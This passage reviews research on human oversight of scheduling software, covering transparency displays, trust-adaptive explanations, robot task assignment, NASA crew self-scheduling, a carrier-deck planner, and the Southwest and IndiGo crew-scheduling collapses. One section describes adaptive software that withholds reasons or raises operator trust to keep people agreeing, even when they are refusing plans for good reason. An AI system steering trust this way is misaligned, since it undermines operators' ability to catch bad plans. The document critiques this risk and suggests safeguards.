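People may pay more attention to reasons they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 people and then another 88. Participants opened the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although doing so took no extra time. They opened it more often for missions they found difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than always having the fuller display.

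Another option is to show the information without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 people in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, participants were better at noticing when the software's information was wrong, which suggests they checked it more closely, but they chose the right vehicle less often. Extra information sped up decisions, but it made choices significantly more accurate only when a recommendation came with it.

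### Showing how confident the software is

The software could also show its confidence in each plan, to help operators decide which plans to check. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants saw the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and they knew that these meant 90% and 60%. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected 74% of bad plans and accepted 87% of good ones. When it was "highly confident", they rejected only 64% of bad plans but accepted 91% of good ones. These differences roughly cancelled out, so participants who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

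Confidence labels helped more in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots got advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. A 60% label is harder to use, because rejecting all such advice would be wrong more often than right.

A flood scheduler whose model has no levees may also assign high confidence to a plan that does not account for a cracked one. Cancro and colleagues recommend also showing how far the present case differs from the software's training cases, because high confidence means little in unfamiliar conditions. The graph in the Australian experiments has a similar limit. Participants could notice a missing condition because the map showed it, but an operator who has not heard about the cracked levee will not notice its absence from the scheduler's reasons.

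Explaining the software's rules in advance takes no time during the mission. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students steered a simulated ship with an aid that recommended turns to avoid collisions. The instructions explained that the aid took account of the right-of-way rules at sea. The students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. But the earlier aid had ignored those rules, so the students may have agreed more because the advice itself was closer to what they had learned. In a second experiment, confidence ratings brought no benefit.

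### Adjusting the reasons to the operator's trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had software estimate each person's trust and workload to decide how much to explain. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, much as in Bhat's experiments. Half of the buildings contained gunmen. A robot recommended light or heavy armor and was right 70% of the time. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, but meeting gunmen in light armor added 20 seconds.

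At low transparency, the robot recommended an armor and reported whether it had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The software cannot observe trust or workload directly, so it treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high. It estimates these states from whether the person follows the advice and how long they take to respond. Akash and colleagues fitted this model, a partially observable Markov decision process, to data from 196 people who completed one mission at each level of transparency. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice 98% of the time, and a person with low trust refuses it 99.7% of the time. Responses take 0.7 seconds on average when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high.

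The software updates its estimate after every response. It starts with an 87% probability that trust is high. If the person then refuses the advice, the probability becomes

0.87 × 0.02 / (0.87 × 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 12%

The model also predicts how the two states will change with each level of transparency. These predictions depend on which armor the robot recommends and whether its previous advice was right. The software then chooses the level with the highest expected reward over the current and later buildings:

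reward = −*w* × seconds lost searching − (1 − *w*) × seconds spent deciding

A second spent searching counts the same as a second spent deciding when *w* is 0.5, and about ten times as much when *w* is 0.91.

The costs determine when the software should want people to follow the robot. If the robot recommends light armor, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so the expected search times are

follow (light armor): 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

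refuse (heavy armor): 7 seconds

If the robot recommends heavy armor, following the advice takes 7 seconds and refusing it takes an average of 17. People therefore earn a higher reward when they refuse advice to wear light armor and follow advice to wear heavy armor. Someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armor would average 7 seconds per building, compared with 8 for someone who followed all its advice.

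The thermal images could improve on both strategies by showing people which buildings are safe for light armor, but the reward calculation leaves out this benefit. For a given recommendation, it treats the advice as equally likely to be right whether people follow or refuse it. The calculation therefore includes the images' effect on how likely people are to agree, but not their usefulness in spotting bad advice.

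### How well the adjustments worked

Akash and colleagues tested three values of *w* in two experiments with 100 and 97 new participants. With *w* at 0.5, the software mostly chose medium transparency and never showed the images. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated that trust was very likely to be high.

Participants made the best decisions with constant high transparency, but they responded faster with constant low or medium transparency. The adaptive versions fell in between on both measures. For example, the version with *w* at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than constant medium transparency. Designers can therefore adjust *w* to favor accuracy or speed.

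The experiments do not show that the benefit came from estimating trust. A version that mixed medium and high transparency at random might also have produced results between the two, but Akash and colleagues did not test one.

It is also doubtful that the software was estimating trust. Its "high trust" state is almost the same as following the advice, and nobody asked the participants how much they trusted the robot. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between people's ratings of trust and how often they followed advice, which fits the review by Patton and Wickens. Someone who refuses advice because a thermal image shows a gunman is using the robot well, but the software records a drop in trust. It may also classify a slow, careful check as high workload.

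Akash and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. They assumed that trust and workload do not affect each other. They also fitted their model to missions with constant transparency, although the adaptive versions sometimes changed the transparency level rapidly from building to building.

### The risk of steering people's trust

Software that controls which reasons people see can also withhold reasons to keep people agreeing. With *w* at 0.5, the software sometimes chose low transparency after a correct recommendation because this was most likely to keep trust high. It did so only when the robot recommended heavy armor, where wrongly following the advice wastes only 4 seconds. In the flood example, the same method might hide the battery estimates because operators who see them refuse more plans.

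The software also steers the operator's trust toward the accuracy its designers measured beforehand. If the flood scheduler was right 95% of the time in testing, the software may treat a series of refusals as undertrust and change the display to raise the operator's trust. But the operator may be refusing because the levee has cracked and the scheduler's plans have become dangerous. Raising trust would then weaken the operator's judgment in the kind of situation where designers rely on it.

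Fixed displays also influence trust, but operators can learn what a fixed display leaves out. When a display keeps changing, they may not know whether a reason is missing because it does not matter or because the software has hidden it.

One safeguard is to let the software highlight or add reasons but never remove the operator's access to them. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display was always one click away, though 21 of the 88 participants never opened it. Designers could also replay past cases with known outcomes and reward the software for choosing displays that help people both accept good plans and reject bad ones, rather than for the average accuracy of the advice.

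## Who should make the schedule: assembly teams, astronauts and carrier decks

In most of the experiments so far, software drew up a plan and the operator accepted, edited or rejected it. A worker might instead choose only their own tasks and leave the rest to the software, or make the whole schedule while the software checks it for errors. Researchers have tried such divisions of the work with small assembly teams, with people doing astronauts' planning, and in a simulation of an aircraft carrier's deck.

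### Sharing out work on an assembly team

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, had 24 people each build a Lego model with a robot and a researcher acting as a human assistant. The model came as eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch each kit from a station, checking its contents, and then build it. The participant and the assistant could do either job, but the robot could only fetch. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

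Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all 16 jobs. In another, the participant picked their own jobs and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all of them. Under all three, the robot's scheduling software, Tercio, decided the order of the jobs.

| Who assigned the jobs | Seconds to make the schedule | Seconds to assemble the model | Total |
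|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Both | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The robot was significantly faster than either alternative at both stages. Most of its advantage over the participants came from making the schedule, which accounts for 285 seconds of the 347-second difference between the top and bottom rows. Participants wrote their assignments on paper and made each kind of schedule only once, so practice or a better tool might narrow that gap.

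Participants who had a say in the schedule gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues link this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long they need for a job and overestimate how long others need. The robot may have made the bias worse. In another group, a human colleague replaced the robot and pretended to make the schedules that Tercio produced. When people in this group picked only their own jobs, they took on about 11% less work than Tercio would have given them.

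Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign the jobs themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best. One participant said that planning for three workers "was a headache". Another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign jobs but let people override it.

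Greater trust does not seem to explain the preference. After each session, participants rated whether the robot was trustworthy and whether they and the robot trusted each other, and neither rating differed significantly between the arrangements. Participants may have preferred the arrangement simply because it saved them five minutes of paperwork. They were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with the robot and had no job at stake. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that factory workers might feel differently about giving up control for years.

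### Losing track of the team

People who leave the schedule to a robot may know less about what their team is doing. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* by repeating the Lego task with 20 new people, about seven for each arrangement. Each participant had three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the researchers stopped the team and gave the participant a surprise test on what each member was doing, had done and would do next. Listing a wrong job or leaving out a right one counted as a mistake.

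| Average number of mistakes | Participant assigned jobs | Both assigned jobs | Robot assigned jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About current jobs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| About all jobs done so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

When the robot assigned everything, people made significantly more mistakes about current jobs than when they shared the assigning, and significantly more about past jobs than when people assigned everything themselves. They were also less confident that they knew what the team was doing. The numbers for past jobs are surprisingly high for a team that had worked for just over three minutes, so some people may have misread the question.

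It is unclear whether people stayed informed because they had authority over the schedule or because they spent longer with it. Participants in the earlier experiment took about five minutes to assign all the jobs. Someone who did that and then studied the result for three minutes had more than twice as long to learn it as someone who received it from the robot. If the extra time made the difference, a longer briefing might restore awareness without handing the scheduling back to the worker.

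The test also included a question about who would do the remaining work if the robot dropped out. This question came closest to measuring whether someone could take over, but Gombolay and colleagues report no scores for it.

They recommend that a person keep the main authority if that person will probably have to step in, or if a poor response would have serious consequences. Otherwise the robot can have it. In the first experiment, leaving the assignments to the robot saved 347 seconds per model. If poor awareness added 30 minutes to every takeover (a figure invented for this example), the robot would still save time overall as long as fewer than about one model in five needed a takeover, since 347 / 1,800 is 19%. If a bad takeover could injure someone, even rare takeovers might justify keeping a person in charge.

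Gombolay and colleagues also suggest shared control as a middle ground for many applications. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants who shared control spent much less time scheduling than those with full control, and they knew their teammates' current jobs well. But they made nearly as many mistakes about past jobs as those who left all the scheduling to the robot, and shared schedules took almost as long to carry out as those participants made alone.

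### Preferred tasks and idle time

Workers who give up control of the schedule can still tell the scheduler which jobs they prefer, but honoring those preferences can slow the team down. In an invented example, Ann and Ben have six kits to fetch and build. Each takes 2 minutes to fetch a kit, but Ann takes 4 minutes to build one and Ben takes 2. If Ann does all the fetching and Ben all the building, each works for 12 minutes. If Ann only builds, because she prefers it, the best plan has her build four kits while Ben fetches all six and builds two, and each works for 16 minutes.

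If a robot takes over the fetching at 2 minutes per kit, the job takes 12 minutes again, ignoring waits for parts. Ann can build two kits while Ben builds four, so her preference no longer delays the team, but she has nothing to do for 4 of the 12 minutes.

Gombolay and colleagues tested how people react to such schedules. In an experiment with 18 people, the robot asked whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 chose building. Each person then worked with three schedules. One included at most one job of the kind they disliked, one ignored their preference, and one included at most one job of the kind they liked. The researchers chose schedules that would take the team about the same time.

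Afterwards, participants said they would rather work with a robot that respected their preferences. But they had the most work, 448 seconds on average, when the schedule went against their preferences, compared with 373 when the robot honored their preferences and 345 when it ignored them. This happened because the assistant was usually the faster builder, so efficient schedules had the participant do more of the fetching. Participants tended to rate the robot and team more highly when they had more work, although the correlation was significant for only four of the 21 statements they rated.

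A further experiment with 18 people varied preferences and workload separately. The robot gave each person only jobs they liked or only jobs they disliked, and either a normal amount of work or about half that much. The team's total time again stayed roughly constant. Participants gave significantly better ratings on at least ten statements when they had jobs they liked, and on at least ten when they had more work.

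Participants found the robot significantly more trustworthy when it kept them busier, although the team was no faster. When they had both the jobs they preferred and plenty of work, they felt more strongly that the team had finished in the least time possible. Ratings of trust and efficiency can therefore depend on what work the schedule gives the rater, and may show little about how good the schedule is.

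Gombolay and colleagues warn that giving people their favorite jobs may do more harm than good if it leaves them idle. This may not hold for tired workers who would welcome a break. Because the researchers held the team's total time constant, the experiments do not show how much delay people would accept to get jobs they like.

### Astronauts who plan their own day

Astronauts on the International Space Station follow a schedule that a large team on the ground makes. If they fall behind or get ahead, they ask that team how to rearrange it. Astronauts far from Earth could lose a lot of time waiting for an answer, so NASA is studying "self-scheduling", in which astronauts make or change the schedule themselves.

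NASA's software for this, Playbook, divides the work in the opposite way to the assembly robot. The astronaut has to find a schedule that works by dragging activities onto a timeline, and Playbook marks in red any activity that breaks a rule, such as a limit on when it can take place.

In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski tested Playbook with 31 people, most of whom had little scheduling experience. Some placed 24 activities in a nearly empty timeline, while others rearranged a timeline that already contained most of them. Each person did their task nine times. Average trust was 5.94 out of 7 on the twelve-item trust questionnaire, and average workload was 44 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX.

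Trust correlated strongly with several usability ratings, including how attractive (r = 0.69), dependable (0.67) and efficient (0.64) people found Playbook. It had no significant correlation with workload, scheduling experience or a general tendency to trust automation. Marquez and colleagues conclude that usability may play a larger role in how people learn to trust such software, and suggest user-friendly features as a way to calibrate trust.

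The correlations only weakly support that suggestion. Participants rated trust and usability at the end of the same session, and asking whether software is dependable is close to asking whether people trust it. Playbook also worked reliably throughout, so high trust was reasonable, but the study cannot show whether people would trust an attractive tool less when it failed. If they would not, better usability could cause overtrust.

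NASA has since studied self-scheduling in HERA, a sealed habitat in Houston where volunteers live as a crew. In one series of four missions with 16 crew members, each crew sometimes had to plan a whole day for everyone. *Crew Scheduling Performance* (Marquez and Karasinski, 2022) describes a design in which only the last two crews had help from Playbook. One aid suggested ways to fix a rule violation, and the other marked times when an activity could not take place.

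*Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) reports that crews with scheduling aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer rules, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only two crews in each group, one unusually good or bad crew could have produced gaps of this size. If the effect is real, software can do part of the scheduling work while the crew keeps authority over the schedule.

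On other days, the crews received a finished schedule in which they could move certain activities. They moved about one in four of these activities, according to preliminary results in *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025). About half of the moves changed the start time by no more than 30 minutes, and a third by no more than 10. Crews brought a later activity forward to the present, postponed one that was due, or slightly adjusted an upcoming one.

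Marquez takes the small changes as a sign that crews found them worth the effort. Many were probably corrections to make the timeline match what the crew was actually doing. A ground team behind a long signal delay would be slow to make such corrections, and crew members can make them without planning the whole day. Some of the assembly workers wanted a similar arrangement, in which someone else made the schedule and they could change it.

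### Telling a carrier-deck planner what matters

On an aircraft carrier, supervisors have to revise the schedule quickly when a launch catapult breaks or an aircraft develops a leak. MIT researchers built a planner called DCAP (Deck operations Course of Action Planner) to help US Navy supervisors do this. At the time, the supervisors had no computerized planning aids and relied on rules of thumb learned on the job.

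Ryan, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System*, describe how an operator gives DCAP priorities. The operator sets overall priorities by dragging four groups (aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) onto a five-level scale. These rankings set the weights in the planner's objective function. The operator can also mark individual aircraft as priorities and slide their tasks along a timeline to request an earlier or later time. The planner must obey limits such as fuel, but it can depart from the operator's requests if it cannot satisfy them.

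DCAP then displays the current and proposed schedules for each aircraft, one above the other. A diamond-shaped chart shows which of the four groups would do better or worse under the new plan. The schedule doesn't change until the operator accepts the new plan.

### How the planner compared with rules of thumb

The MIT team consulted more than two dozen experienced Navy personnel and drew up nine rules from their answers. For example, supervisors change the schedule as little as possible, spread the work evenly over the deck and land an aircraft with a fuel leak early. They land an aircraft with a hydraulic failure late, because it may crash or get stuck and close the landing strip to the aircraft behind it.

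Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, tested these rules against DCAP in three simulated emergencies. One operator replanned each emergency 30 times using the rules and 30 times using the planner. The planner looked for the schedule with the lowest value of

cost = sum over all tasks of (aircraft's priority × time when the task is finished)

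with priorities from 1 to 5. It stopped searching after about half a second. The table shows the main differences.

| Emergency | Rules did better on | Planner did better on |
|---|---|---|
| A catapult fails while 20 aircraft are launching | how long aircraft and crew had to be active | nothing |
| Two of 20 returning aircraft develop faults | how soon the aircraft with a fuel leak landed | total mission time, aircraft activity, waiting to land |
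| Two aircraft must launch while 18 are landing, one with a fuel leak | total mission time, aircraft and crew activity, taxiing, waiting to land, how soon the leaking aircraft landed | nothing |

Of the 17 comparisons Ryan and colleagues count, the rules did better on 11, the planner did better on three, and three showed no significant difference. Many of the differences were small. Total mission time did not differ significantly in the first emergency, and it differed by only about a minute in the second and third, which took roughly 55 and 46 minutes.

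The 30 runs differed because the simulation varied how long tasks took. They did not compare the software with a group of experts, so they do not show how much supervisors differ in skill or how well they apply their rules when tired. The Navy kept no performance records suitable for checking the simulation, so the researchers based it on interviews, videos and visits, and Navy staff reviewed it.

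Ryan and colleagues trace several of the planner's losses to facts missing from its model. In the first emergency, it used average times for crew to reach the equipment instead of their actual positions. This probably explains why its plans kept the crew active about a minute longer per person. In the third, it moved almost every aircraft to a new place in the landing order. Each move caused a small delay that was missing from its model, and together these delays cancelled the benefit of the new order.

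When someone walked too close to a catapult, the deck's safety rules put the catapult out of use until the person moved away. An earlier version of the planner mistook this for a permanent failure and made a new schedule without the catapult. The rules of thumb were based on the assumption that the person would soon move.

### When an expert should trust the planner less

The second emergency is harder to judge because the planner and the rules served different goals. The rules moved the leaking aircraft up 11 places in the landing order, while the planner moved it up one. The planner had given this aircraft the highest priority and made sure it would land with enough fuel, but nothing in its formula rewarded a wider safety margin. Its plan finished the mission in 54.4 minutes, compared with 55.5 under the rules.

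Ryan and colleagues suggest that experts may be more cautious than necessary, since the planner's thinner margins caused no serious safety problems in the simulation. But 30 runs are too few to rule out a rare disaster. A plan that loses an aircraft once in 100 missions would have about a 74% chance of completing 30 runs without a loss (0.99 to the power of 30). The runs also couldn't reveal a danger that the simulation left out. A supervisor who gives up one minute to protect against losing an aircraft may be making a good trade.

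An expert therefore has good reason to trust the planner less when they can name something it leaves out, such as a person who is about to step away from a catapult, or when they want a safety margin that its formula gives no weight to. A general dislike of automation is a poor reason, and a supervisor who acts on it could lose the planner's advantages. In the second emergency, the planner's landing order cut the aircraft's combined waiting time from 223 to 209 minutes. A supervisor might keep much of that reduction by using DCAP to request an earlier landing for the leaking aircraft and letting the planner order the others. Ryan and colleagues also propose building the experts' rules into the planner as constraints or goals.

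## Airline crew-scheduling breakdowns at Southwest and IndiGo

The carrier-deck planner rescheduled about 20 aircraft at a time, whereas a large airline has to match thousands of flights a day with aircraft, pilots and cabin crew, and a change to one flight can disrupt several later ones. Southwest Airlines lost control of its schedule in December 2022, when a winter storm produced crew changes faster than its schedulers could process them. IndiGo, India's largest airline, had a similar collapse in December 2025 because its rosters had too little slack to cope with new rules on pilots' rest.

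### Southwest's holiday breakdown

Winter Storm Elliott reached Southwest's network on December 21, 2022. From then until January 2, the airline cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights and disrupted over two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023).

Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, and Murray (2023), president of its pilots' union, gave the most detailed accounts of the Southwest breakdown at a February 2023 Senate hearing, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Both had a stake in the explanation, since the airline was defending its record and the union had complained about the crew-scheduling systems for years, but they agree on much of the sequence of events.

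Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of December 21 to the morning of December 23, and almost all its Chicago Midway flights from midday on December 22 to the end of December 23. These were its two largest stations, and a quarter of its flight crews were based there. Crews generally work three-day trips across the network, so when a crew could not leave Denver on the first day, its flights from other cities on the second and third days also had no crew.

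In a big storm, Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well ahead of departure. This time the weather was worse than forecast, communication between its control centers broke down, and it cancelled many flights shortly before they were due to leave. Murray says schedulers had already built plans for the next day when a wave of late cancellations on December 22 forced them to start over.

According to Watterson, the weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem by December 24. On December 26, Southwest decided to cut its schedule by about two-thirds for three days. The airline's own review gives the cut as from about 4,000 daily departures to 1,500 (Southwest Airlines, 2023). Normal flying resumed on December 30.

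### Why the software's solutions were out of date

Southwest used separate programs to repair different parts of its schedule. Murray describes Baker, which the airline built to rearrange aircraft and passengers, and SkySolver, a GE Aerospace product that reassigned crews. Baker took little account of crews, so it could produce a recovery plan that no available crew could fly. SkySolver generated its own solutions for pilots and flight attendants, which could conflict with Baker's plan. The combined plan could therefore fail even when each program performed well on its own objectives.

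SkySolver also depended on schedulers to keep the crew records current. Watterson testified that the software never stopped working, but that schedulers could not keep up with the changes. Without updated records, SkySolver could not find crews for flights that had none.

In an invented example, a crew is due to fly from Denver to Nashville and then take a 4 p.m. flight to Baltimore. The airline cancels the Denver flight at noon, but nobody updates the crew's record until 5 p.m. Until then, the software counts the Baltimore flight as covered. When the record shows that the flight has no crew, it is an hour past departure time and the passengers are still in Nashville.

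Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, described the same difficulty in an interview that Murray quotes, saying the software could not help because it was "having to solve problems that were already in the past". Murray also testified that SkySolver was never designed to do this.

Schedulers therefore had to track and reassign crews by hand, which meant more phone calls. Some crew members waited on hold for hours, if they got through at all. The airline's hotel-booking system for crews could not keep up either. Pilots and flight attendants without a room could not get the rest they needed before their next flight, which led to further reassignments. Over the Christmas weekend, crew schedulers told dispatchers that they could not take any more inquiries.

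Passengers had similar trouble with a different set of phone lines. Southwest reported in its notices an average wait of more than two hours and a maximum of four. The Department of Transportation found that the airline had to drop thousands of calls to restart the hold music, because callers who heard silence thought the line was dead.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an airline's schedulers can process 60 crew changes an hour, and 50 arrive in a normal hour. In a storm, 90 arrive. The backlog is

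backlog = hours × (changes arriving per hour − changes processed per hour)

If 90 changes arrive each hour and schedulers handle 60, the backlog after ten hours is 10 × (90 − 60) = 300 changes. If schedulers handle them in order, a new change waits 300 / 60 = 5 hours. The crew records are then five hours behind events, and many flights will be due to leave before anyone sees that they have no crew.

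When the storm ends and arrivals fall back to 50 an hour, the schedulers reduce the backlog by only 10 changes an hour. They need 30 hours to clear the 300 changes that built up in ten, even if they get every change right the first time. If old information forces them to redo a quarter of their work, they complete only 45 changes an hour, and the backlog keeps growing in normal weather. The table shows what could happen to the 300 changes after the storm.

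| After the storm | Changes arriving per hour | Changes completed per hour | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule, no rework | 50 | 60 | 30 hours |
| Normal schedule, a quarter redone | 50 | 45 | never |
| Normal schedule, a quarter redone, one-third more schedulers | 50 | 60 | 30 hours |
| Reduced schedule, a quarter redone | 20 | 45 | 12 hours |

Overload can create more overload here, as it does in Clare's simulation, but in these cases it does so without any fall in trust. The consequences are also more immediate than in the prompt experiments, because an airliner can't fly without a crew, while the vehicles in those experiments could carry on without the operator.

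The last row suggests why Southwest recovered after cutting its schedule. With fewer flights, fewer things could go wrong each hour, and schedulers had time to find out where crews were. The table leaves out the changes a mass cancellation itself creates, which can be considerable. Murray says Southwest's cut separated more crews from their aircraft, because the airline cancelled every flight it considered uncrewed without asking dispatchers to check which crews were available.

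### Weather, staffing and management

At the hearing, Watterson called poor winter resilience the root cause (US Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). Southwest had too little deicing equipment at key airports, and the cold affected jet bridges and ground vehicles. This explains how the breakdown started better than why it lasted. Watterson conceded that other airlines had coped with the weather. More deicing equipment would not have helped in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 Southwest cancellations, which Murray blames on crew scheduling.

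Murray also testified that other airlines used SkySolver during Elliott without trouble, which would suggest that Southwest's problems came from how it used the program and connected it to its other systems. But those airlines may have had far fewer late cancellations, so the storm may not have tested their software as hard. According to Southwest's review, the vendor has since developed a way for Southwest "and other airlines" to work through a backlog of broken crew schedules, which suggests that the product itself had lacked this ability.

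A shortage of pilots is a less convincing explanation, because between 1,000 and 2,500 Southwest pilots a day were "deadheading", or riding as passengers to another city. Murray adds that very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer at the time. That is weaker evidence, since Murray also says the crew lists were inaccurate, and a pilot assigned to a flight on the computer may have been stuck somewhere else.

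Southwest may instead have been short of schedulers. The union says the airline had no extra schedulers in reserve when the storm arrived. Afterwards, Southwest trained other employees to help with crew scheduling in extreme weather. In the example above, with one-third more schedulers, the backlog would slowly shrink instead of growing.

Blaming management is compatible with the other explanations, because managers had decided how many schedulers to employ and which software to replace. Managers also had some warning. The union says it had raised concerns about crew scheduling since 2014, and Jordan told reporters in November 2022 that the airline had outgrown its tools.

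### Southwest's penalty and repairs

The US Department of Transportation ordered Southwest to pay a $140 million civil penalty, 30 times larger than any it had imposed before (*DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). Only $35 million of this was to be paid to the government in cash. Southwest received credit for the rest, $72 million for future vouchers to delayed passengers and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given out. The airline estimated its total losses from the breakdown at more than $1.1 billion (Fortune, 2023).

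The penalty was for late refunds, late notice of cancellations and inadequate phone service, so it does not establish what caused the breakdown. Southwest settled without admitting any violation. The department had also been investigating whether the airline scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, but it closed that investigation without a finding either way.

Watterson told the Senate committee on February 9, 2023, that a fix for the crew software would go live the next day, six weeks after normal flying resumed. Southwest later spent $112.4 million on its operations control center, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) let this spending replace the last $11 million in cash, so Southwest paid the government $24 million.

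The department credits the investment with raising Southwest to third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and flights completed in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, though, and do not show whether the new software could keep up with a storm like Elliott.

### New rest rules at IndiGo

India introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours, including night duty, in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025, to reduce fatigue. Rules like these reduce the work an airline can get from the same number of pilots. If a rule raises weekly rest from 36 hours to 48, for example, each pilot is available for at most 120 hours a week instead of 132. An airline that was already using every available hour would need 10% more pilots to fly the same schedule, while one that already had 10% more pilots than it needed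 could fly it without hiring.

The aviation minister told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply with the new rules and could operate its winter schedule (Naidu, 2025, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). Delays and cancellations began to spread through its network in late November. From December 3 to 5, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. On December 5, it operated only 706 flights. By the time Naidu spoke a few days later, it was operating more than 1,800 a day again.

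Totals for longer periods are less certain. Reports of government answers to parliament give different cancellation figures for all of December, 5,689 (Free Press Journal (2026)) and 6,890 (Kashmir Life's *IndiGo Fined Rs 22.2 Crore After 6890 Flights Cancelled in December*).

### Rosters with no room for delay

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), set up a four-member inquiry, which blamed the disruption mainly on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, and weaknesses in software, management structure and operational control, according to The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026).

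The regulator said IndiGo had planned its rosters right up to the duty limits, with minimal margins for recovery (Free Press Journal, *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms*, 2026). It said the airline had relied more on deadheading, long duty periods and "tail swaps", in which an airline changes the aircraft assigned to a flight.

A roster like this can be legal and still fail on most days. Under a ten-hour limit, if a crew's planned duty lasts nine hours and 50 minutes, a 15-minute delay means another crew has to take the last flight, whereas a planned duty of eight and a half hours leaves room for a delay of an hour and a half. Deadheading and tail swaps add dependencies, since a late flight may be carrying the crew for a different one.

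Slack in a crew roster costs money every day but saves money only when something goes wrong. Suppose reserve crews cost an airline $10,000 a day, and a bad day without them causes $500,000 in cancellation costs. If one day in 100 is bad, going without reserves costs $5,000 a day on average, which is cheaper than keeping them. If a new rule makes bad days five times as frequent, the average rises to $25,000 and keeping reserves is cheaper. But a scheduler whose objective function includes only crew costs will leave out the reserves in both cases.

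The regulator has not published the objective function of IndiGo's software, so it is unclear whether the software itself removed the slack. Managers may have set it to maximize the use of crews and aircraft, or they may have sold too many flights for any schedule to include reserves.

Either way, the software may have matched the managers' goals closely, but those goals left too little room for recovery. The regulator fined IndiGo for six violations, including failing to balance commercial aims against crew fatigue.

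### Whether IndiGo had enough pilots

IndiGo admitted to the regulator that it had failed to anticipate how many crew it would need under the new rules, according to The Week's *IndiGo's operational failure prompts DGCA to form new 4-member panel* (2025). The regulator later wrote of the "mismanagement of adequate flight crew", which suggests that IndiGo had enough pilots but used them badly.

The available numbers mostly support the regulator's wording. Tripathi reported in Hindustan Times that, according to an internal government document, IndiGo had 4,575 pilots for its 307 Airbus aircraft in November, 891 more than an international benchmark required. However, the benchmark works out to a fixed 12 pilots per aircraft and does not account for how many hours a day the airline flies each one.

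IndiGo's own estimate of how many pilots it needed is a stricter test. In January 2026, the airline told the regulator that it needed 2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers to operate under the full rules after February 10, and that it had 2,400 and 2,240. The November total would still have been about 6% above the combined requirement of 4,330, if the two counts cover the same fleet and the network was similar.

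IndiGo could have had enough pilots overall but too few who could fill the roles needed on a given night, particularly if it had not realigned its rosters in time. A spare first officer cannot replace a missing captain, and a pilot who has reached the limit on night duty cannot take another night flight.

The published findings do not list weather among the main causes, and the minister, Naidu, said India's other airlines were operating smoothly. He also ruled out a fault in AMSS, a messaging system used in air traffic control, according to DT Next's *Inquiry against Indigo on, will take strict action against airline* (2025).

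IndiGo gives a milder account in a summary published in the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). The airline calls the breakdown a one-off event caused by a "confluence of unfortunate and partially unforeseen circumstances", and says the DGCA reached the same conclusion. The DGCA's published findings are much harsher. The second phase of the rules also had a fixed start date, and IndiGo had told the government it was ready.

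The regulator, the DGCA, may share some of the blame, since the government had relied on IndiGo's assurances. The aviation ministry ordered an internal inquiry at the DGCA. The Wire reported that in December a parliamentary committee found both DGCA officials and IndiGo's chief operating officer evasive in their answers.

### IndiGo's penalties and recovery

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.45 million). Most of this was a daily penalty for 68 days of not following the new rules. IndiGo also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as the airline makes reforms.

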